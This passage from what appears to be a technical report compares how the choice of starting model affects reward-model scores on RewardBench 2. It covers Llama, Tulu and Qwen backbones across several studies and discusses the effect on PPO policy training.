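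Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with different starting models, data and hyperparameters. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores (%) for the best model from each starting model after training on the same mixture of Tulu and Skywork comparisons. Tulu 3 is the Allen Institute for AI's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. "Ties" are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

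| Starting model | Average | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

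Instruction tuning affected average accuracy more than the model family did. It added 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, while the reward models built on the two instruction-tuned models differed by only half a point. Four of the starting models are versions of the same pretrained Llama, yet their reward models range from 64.9% to 72.8%. A reward model therefore inherits some abilities that its backbone gained after pretraining.

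The families differ more on particular skills. The Qwen-based model is 10 points better at mathematics than the one on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 10 points worse on safety. It also beats the reward models on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models at mathematics. Malik and colleagues point out that Qwen models are themselves strong at mathematics. But the 10-point lead depends on the training data, falling to 4.9 points with Skywork comparisons alone and 0.6 points with Tulu comparisons alone. The mathematics test has only 183 questions, so part of this variation is probably noise.

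In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. They used one small dataset, HelpSteer2, and chose a learning rate for each model. Replacing Llama 3 with the best model of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently among the better alternatives.

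Ahrabian and colleagues also found that the stage of training matters. Starting from the supervised fine-tuned Tulu model instead of the pretrained Llama raised the score from 72.9% to 84.2%, mostly through gains on safety and the harder chat questions. Starting from models with further alignment training lowered the score by 3% to 5%. In Malik and colleagues' results, the average for Tulu rose slightly after DPO, so the drop may depend on the benchmark or the amount of preference data.

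Even a very large preference dataset doesn't remove the differences between starting models. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from the same 26 million comparisons, but on RewardBench 2 the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1% and the one built on Qwen3 8B scores 78.4%. Most of the difference comes from following precise instructions (66.3% for Llama, 50.0% for Qwen) and from ties, while their mathematics scores are almost the same. Among the smaller models, Qwen3 4B scores slightly higher than Llama 3.2 3B, at 75.5% and 74.7%. So neither family is better in general, and Qwen's lead at mathematics in the earlier comparison did not carry over to these newer models.

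The highest-scoring backbone is not always the best choice for reinforcement learning, because the policy improves less when it and the reward model start from different models, as described at the start of the report. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores than all the Tulu-based ones. But the Tulu policies trained with them averaged only 54.5% to 56.4% on a set of standard tasks, barely better than the 54.1% before training. Tulu-based reward models with reasonable benchmark scores produced policies that averaged 59.5% to 60.7% if they were trained on the Tulu comparisons, whose prompts the PPO runs also used. Two that were trained only on Skywork comparisons produced policies that averaged 57.0% and 58.5%, so unfamiliar prompts also lower the results, but by less.

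Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using a good reward model's training recipe to train a new one from the policy's own starting model. This may have a drawback that their tasks don't measure. If reward models keep some of their base model's preferences, a reward model trained this way will probably share the policy's preferences and so be less likely to correct them.
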